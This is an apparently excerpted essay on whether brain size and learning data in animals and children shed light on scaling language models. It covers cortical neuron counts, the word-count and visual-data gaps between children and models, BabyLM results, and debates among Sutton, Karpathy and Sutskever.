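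When brain mass is plotted against body mass on the usual logarithmic axes, the slope is the exponent that relates them. With an exponent of 0.66, doubling body mass makes the brain 1.6 times as heavy. With an exponent above 1, the brain would more than double, so it would take up a growing share of the body.

The plot does not conflict with Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain follows the rules for primates. Her rules relate the number of neurons to the size of the brain, while the plot shows how brain size varies with body size. Hominids could have kept the primate design and grown much larger brains. Sutskever's slope would then be evidence of faster scaling, not of a new kind of brain.

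Sutskever had shown a similar slide in his 2017 talk and suggested a reason for this growth. Once other people became the main threat to early people, being slightly more intelligent raised a person's standing in the group, which encouraged further growth in intelligence. The analogy in AI is self-play, in which systems improve by competing with one another. Sutskever acknowledged that the biological theory had little published support. The plot does not measure intelligence, and its steeper line depends on a few closely related species.

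### Signal speed and the cost of neurons

The biologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke argue that the number of cortical neurons is only part of the explanation. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they combine that number with how densely the neurons are packed, how far apart they are and how fast signals travel between them. People score highest on this combination. Elephants and whales score much lower because their cortex is thin, their neurons are sparse and their signals are slow. Birds benefit from neurons that are small and close together.

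Delay depends on distance divided by speed, so if signals travel twice as far at half the speed, each exchange takes four times as long, and an animal can complete fewer steps of processing before it has to act. This could explain why a whale with many neurons might still be less intelligent than a person. It also makes the theory harder to disprove, since four factors can account for many rankings of a small number of species.

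Individual neurons may differ too. Dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, are shorter and less branched in minke whales than in giraffes, and they have fewer of the small spines where signals arrive. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also cite evidence that all of the minke's cortical neurons contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35 percent in its hoofed relatives. According to one disputed hypothesis, whales evolved large brains to cope with cold water rather than to think better.

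An animal's way of life also limits the size of its brain. More neurons use more energy, which may matter when an animal has to hold its breath. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* compares a killer whale with a beaked whale of similar body size. The killer whale's brain is three times as heavy, but it dives for little more than ten minutes, while the beaked whale can stay down for over two hours. Birds have to keep their brains light enough to fly. An animal may therefore have a small brain because a larger one would use too much energy or weigh too much, even if the larger brain would have made it more intelligent.

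### From neurons to parameters

Even a perfect measure of animal intelligence would provide little direct evidence about language models, because species differ not only in brain size but also in their bodies, their senses, and how much they learn from experience and from each other. Attributing the whole difference between an elephant and a person to brain size is like attributing the whole difference between two companies' models to size when their architectures and training data also differ.

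A parameter in an artificial network usually sets the strength of one connection, so it corresponds more closely to a connection between neurons than to a neuron. If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, doubling the units in both layers quadruples the parameters. Two brains with the same number of neurons could have very different numbers of connections.

The limits that signal speed places on brains apply only partly to neural networks. A slow reaction may get an animal killed, but a network slowed by being spread across distant chips can still calculate the same answer.

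The number of independent cases is also small. Herculano-Houzel's group has data on more than 200 vertebrate species, but related species inherit similar brains, so dozens of primates do not provide dozens of separate tests. The largest brains belong to a few lineages, and the elephant and minke whale counts each come from one animal. The rules also have exceptions. The brown bear has about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for the mass of its cortex, and the raccoon has twice the expected number.

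Within these limits, elephants are good evidence against the claim that brain mass or the total number of neurons is enough on its own. They are not evidence against the claim that cortical neurons matter, because people have many more of them than elephants do. The pilot whale might be evidence against that second claim, if the highest counts of its cortical neurons are right.

The comparisons are still consistent with a weaker claim, that more neurons help when the brain's design uses them well. Deaner's results for primates and the survey of new behaviours in birds both give it some support. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* suggests a possible mechanism. When a brain or network has too few neurons, each one has to help represent many unrelated concepts, and learning to solve one problem interferes with solving another.

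This weaker claim is close to what supporters of scaling need, but it does not specify how much ability extra size will bring. Alexander inferred that AI systems that work like animal brains might improve roughly in proportion to computing power. A ranking of species cannot establish that, because it does not show how much more able one species is than the next. People have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but they also have language and learn from thousands of years of other people's discoveries, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in ability comes from the neurons.

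## How much data animals and people learn from

A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model processes. Critics of scaling take this as evidence that models learn poorly and that more text will not fix them. The same fact could also mean that people have already written enough text, and only the method of learning from it has to improve.

### Words heard and tokens read

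Michael Frank (2023) estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month. Most newer figures fall within this range. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded eight American infants at home for 12 to 14 hours a day, typically for about 960 days, and transcribed between 6 and 27 million words per child.

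DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, that is about 25 trillion words. The table compares this with Frank's bounds.

| Person | Words encountered | Words the model processed for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 4.1 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 410,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little and does not read | 30 million | 830,000 |
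| Twenty-year-old who hears a lot and reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 62,000 |

In 2023, Frank put the gap between the amount of language people and language models learn from at three to five orders of magnitude. It is now about five to six and a half, because training sets have grown. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2 to 7 million words a year, a person would need between 3.5 and 12 million years to get through DeepSeek's training text.

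These ratios compare how much data each learner received, not how much each needed. DeepSeek's model also learned programming, medicine and law, which five-year-olds don't know, and its developers deliberately overtrained it. It would be fairer to compare models and children given similar data, or to measure how much data each needs to reach the same ability.

### LeCun's count of what a child sees

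Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that counting words ignores most of what a child takes in. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out LeCun's calculation:

1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about 1 million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second. Two eyes therefore deliver 20 million bytes a second.
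3. Over four years, that comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.
4. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens, at 2 bytes each, has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a fiftieth as much.

Yann LeCun concludes on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that people learn most of what they know from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

The result depends heavily on the second step. In a later version, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun estimates that the text on the internet and the child's visual input are each about 10¹⁴ bytes. Other estimates put the flow through the optic nerves at only 1 to 10 megabits a second. The table compares these figures with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text, assuming 4 bytes per token.

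| Assumed flow from the eyes | Bytes by age four | Compared with the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 9 times as much |
| 1.7 megabytes a second (implied by LeCun's later figure) | 10¹⁴ | Three-quarters as much |
| 10 megabits a second | 7 × 10¹³ | Half as much |
| 1 megabit a second | 7 × 10¹² | A twentieth as much |

So it is no longer clear that a child receives more bytes than a large model. Bytes are also a poor measure of useful information. A screen of random static contains a huge number of bytes but nothing to learn, and an hour of looking at the same wall provides nearly the same picture over and over. LeCun responds, as Le also records, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A learner can predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. That is true, but it means the value of video depends on its patterns, which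 a byte count does not measure.

People also retain very little information by comparison. The Swaddle's *Kids' Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data* describes an estimate by the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and a colleague that mastering a native language by age 18 takes about 1.5 megabytes of information, about a billionth of LeCun's first figure for vision. Children born blind receive almost none of that visual data but still learn to speak and reason.

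### Video from children's head cameras

LeCun's argument suggests that models might learn faster if they could see as well as read. Researchers have tested this with video from cameras worn on children's heads. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child aged 6 to 25 months, roughly 1 percent of the child's waking life. The network learned to match many words with the everyday objects they named, so at least some word meanings can be learned from real childhood experience without much built-in structure.

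A larger test was less encouraging. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used 863 hours of head-camera video and first measured how closely the speech matched the pictures. They scored each utterance against the scene at that moment and against a random scene, then compared the two sets of scores. A result of 0 means the real pairs matched no better than the random ones, and 1 means the two sets of scores did not overlap.

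| Data | Match between words and pictures |
|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 |
| Video from adults' head cameras | 0.017 |
| Video from children's head cameras | 0.012 |

A parent may talk about going to the park while the child is looking at a shoe. When Lin and colleagues trained two standard kinds of model on the children's video, both scored near chance on picture-based tests of words and grammar. Models of the same two kinds did far better when trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs, with scores close to those of a well-known model trained on pictures and captions from across the web.

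Adding a second sense therefore does not automatically make a model learn faster. Children learn from this loosely matched input, so the models are limited by how they learn from it or by what they lack at the start. A better design may learn more from the same data. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* ("Even the most advanced AI is not yet as intelligent as a baby") reports that in 2026 Frank's team tried a new kind of model that learned more about cause and effect from the same recordings.

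### Training on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words. A child who hears 7 million words a year would take about 14 years to hear that many. A second track allows only 10 million words.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 round did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they did worse than both the Llama model and people. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world, they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This fits the rare-skills theory of scaling laws, because almost every sentence contains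 evidence about grammar but very few contain any particular fact.

The most popular approach was again to imitate childhood by ordering the training text, usually from easy to hard, but changes to the network or the training objective worked better. Pictures and feedback did not close the gap either. The highest overall average in the 100-million-word track, 43.5, came from the previous year's winning text-only design, which the organisers used as a baseline. The best model that learned from a teacher model's feedback averaged 37.6, and the best one trained with pictures averaged 31.1. The design of the picture track may have held those models back, and only one team entered it. BabyLM dropped its separate tracks for pictures and feedback for the 2026 round.

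A language model trained on 100 million words cannot learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits this requires develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 30 to 60 times the upper estimate of the number of words a child has heard by age five, far smaller than the 410,000-fold gap in total words.

### Inborn structure and the size of the genome

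A child may need less data because much of what it needs is inborn. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals rely mainly on inborn behaviour and learn much less than AI researchers tend to assume. A foal, for example, can stand and walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. On this view, evolution corresponds to most of a model's training, and what an animal learns in its lifetime corresponds only to the last stage.

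Zador also pointed out a limit on what evolution can pass on:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
2. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection goes would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.
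3. The genome is therefore about 600,000 times too small to contain a wiring diagram.

Zador called this the genomic bottleneck. The genome has to describe the brain through compact rules, such as which types of cell connect and how connections change with experience. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 2,000 times as much space as the genome.

The human genome is too small to have given children anything like a pretrained model's store of facts. But evolution could have given them a very good way to learn, because the program that trains a neural network is far smaller than the network it produces. The genome's size therefore doesn't limit how much data this inheritance saves them.

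The inheritance doesn't have to include the sounds of a language. Raviv and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network on the speech around each of their eight infants, in the order the child had heard it, but with clean synthetic speech in place of the noisy recordings. The network learned units that corresponded well to English speech sounds. It also learned to predict the sound sequences of thousands of words, but not what the words meant. Grammar is a harder case. Linguists have long argued that children hear too little evidence to work out some rules without inborn help. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) provides training sets of 10 to 100 million words for testing this claim on neural networks.

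### Choosing what to look at

Children choose some of the data they learn from by pointing, asking questions and dropping things to see what happens, while language models train on whatever text a developer supplies. In principle, choosing data can greatly reduce how much a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find a material's melting point among a million possible temperatures, and each test shows whether the melting point is above or below the temperature tested. A learner who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A learner who receives results at random temperatures needs on the order of a million to locate the melting point as precisely.

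When a learner chooses its tests, the error falls exponentially, much as it did when Sorscher and colleagues pruned data for a perceptron. But a learner that can run new tests does not need a huge collection to select from.

Curiosity also helps in simulations. Herald Business' *Curiosity made robots learn like children* reports an experiment in which simulated robots learned to follow spoken-style commands. Some earned extra reward when their predictions were wrong and when they moved in new ways. After 60,000 rounds of training, these robots succeeded 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for robots rewarded only for completing the task. The experiment does not show how large the benefit would be for language, where much of what a child learns comes from listening to others.

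### Learning that speeds up

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that children learn differently from language models. The study used repeated checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese ticked off the words their child said. Frank modelled the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If κ is 1, each hour of speech the child hears raises the odds by the same amount, and if κ is larger, later hours raise them by more.

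The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 20 percent chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance at 22 months is about 41 percent with κ = 10.6, compared with about 22 percent with κ = 1.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on 500,000 to 24 million words from recorded conversations with children. For these models, κ was around 1. The loss above the floor followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.32, so each doubling of the data reduced that loss by about 20 percent, whereas children's returns rose with experience.

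A power law in data may therefore be a property of how language models learn rather than of learning in general. The evidence is limited because saying a word is different from predicting it, parents' reports also reflect how talkative a child is, and the study tested only one small model design with a standard training method. Frank suggests that children's learning accelerates because their memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. For example, a child who knows the word "cup" can guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the object next to the cup.

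Brains may also learn more from each experience by replaying it. At the end of each simulated day, Raviv and colleagues had their network replay some speech from earlier days, as the brain is thought to do during sleep. This replay was key to matching the children's progress. Developers already repeat data, so replay is similar to an existing method.

### Brain computation multiplied by experience

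In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed that the ability of a brain or neural network depends on its total training computation, which is the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by how long it learns. Cannell estimated a brain's operations per second from the number of its connections and how often it uses them.

| Brain | Operations per second | Learning time | Total operations |
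|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹¹ | 10 days | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 10¹⁴ | 8 months | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 years | 2 × 10²² |
| Human | 10¹⁶ | 30 years | 10²⁵ |

Cannell put GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³, between ravens and people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 10²⁵, would match an adult. These totals could be off by a factor of ten or more. Cannell also counted animals' learning only until maturity, but people's until about age 30.

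It is also difficult to rank such different learners by one measure of ability, because they are good at different things, such as catching mice for a cat and writing code for a language model. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes LeCun's estimate that a cat has 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in total, which equals DeepSeek-V4-Pro's number of parameters. LeCun considers the cat smarter than the best AI, while Cannell's measure puts the model 5,000 times ahead.

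Elephants provide a clearer test. They have about a third as many cortical neurons as people. If operations rise in proportion to cortical neurons, an elephant performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by age 30, while a six-year-old child has performed only 2 × 10²⁴. By this measure, the elephant should be more capable than the child, who can already tell stories and has begun to read.

Cannell's explanation is that large-brained animals are limited by their data. An animal learns almost entirely from its own experience. People also learn through language from a compressed record of others' discoveries, which grows with each generation. Whales have an extra disadvantage because the open ocean offers few chances to use tools. The believer in *Will scaling work?* similarly suggests that language and human intelligence improved each other, much as a model might improve by training on the output of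 similar models.

### Apes raised among people

If apes and people differed only in the data they learn from, an ape raised like a human child should become much more like a person. Several researchers have tried raising apes this way. In the 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua kept up with the boy in many physical tasks but never learned to speak. Another chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say only about four words after years of training. Speech was an unfair test, since apes have poor control over their voices.

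Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around people and communicated with symbols on a keyboard, did much better. In a study published in 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave Kanzi 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to carry out from habit. He carried out 72 percent correctly, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. So better data brought out abilities that nobody sees in wild bonobos. But Kanzi was eight, and the girl soon went far beyond that level while Kanzi did not.

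Human children also differ from other apes as learners before they have absorbed much culture. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, children got about 74 percent right and the apes about 35 percent. Children seem to be especially good at getting data from other people.

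Children can also create language. In the late 1970s, Nicaragua opened schools that brought together deaf children who had no shared language. The children developed their own sign language, and younger pupils who learned it from them made its grammar more regular. TechCentral's *Why AI gets smarter as it scales* describes a mathematical study of a similar process in simplified neural networks. Each generation of networks learned from the previous one's output, and the language became more structured and easier to learn, but only if the networks had enough layers.

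The evidence supports part of Cannell's account. Culture gives people far better data than any other animal has, and no one could rediscover farming and algebra in a single lifetime. But apes cannot use most of that data even when people provide it, so data quality does not explain the whole difference between apes and people.

### Squirrels and ghosts

In September 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel that language models were the wrong route to intelligence. Sutton argued that animals learn by acting and observing what happens, and that nobody shows a squirrel the correct action to copy. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding people, because language adds little to what squirrels and people share.

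Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied in October that animals are a misleading example because they do not start from nothing. A zebra, for example, can run soon after birth. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they use pretraining on human text as a crude substitute. Karpathy concluded that the resulting models are "ghosts", imitations distilled from what people have written, rather than animals.

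Patel also disagreed with Sutton's sharp division between imitation and experience. Children learn a great deal by copying, and a model trained to imitate human text can then learn from its own attempts, as reasoning models do.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever agreed with Karpathy that evolution may well explain why people see and move so well. He thought it was less likely to explain why they learn mathematics or programming from so few examples, since their ancestors did neither. A teenager can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning in general, though the teenager also already has 16 years of experience with moving objects.

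The genomic bottleneck weakens the analogy between pretraining and evolution. If people mainly inherit a good way of learning, training a model on more text would not reproduce it.

### What scaling laws leave open

The published Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 4.2 for an infinitely large model trained once on 60 million words, though the formula was fitted to far larger datasets. At that loss, the model would typically give the correct token a probability of only 1.5 percent. It could not hold a conversation, unlike a five-year-old who has heard the same number of words.

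The scaling curve measures next-token prediction, so this comparison does not put children below it. As Patel's sceptic notes, language models already predict the next token better than people do. Children use the words they hear to learn what others mean and want, and they become capable without becoming good at prediction. A limit on how far a given amount of text can reduce loss is therefore not a limit on what a learner can do with that text. Scaling laws describe one way of learning, which a shortage of text limits more than it limits learning in general.

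Better learning is possible, but none of the proposed explanations for the gap between DeepSeek's model and a five-year-old yet comes with a method for closing it. Kim and colleagues' best recipe made each unique token worth about five under the standard recipe. If the gap came entirely from inefficient learning, a fivefold improvement would still leave a factor of about 80,000.
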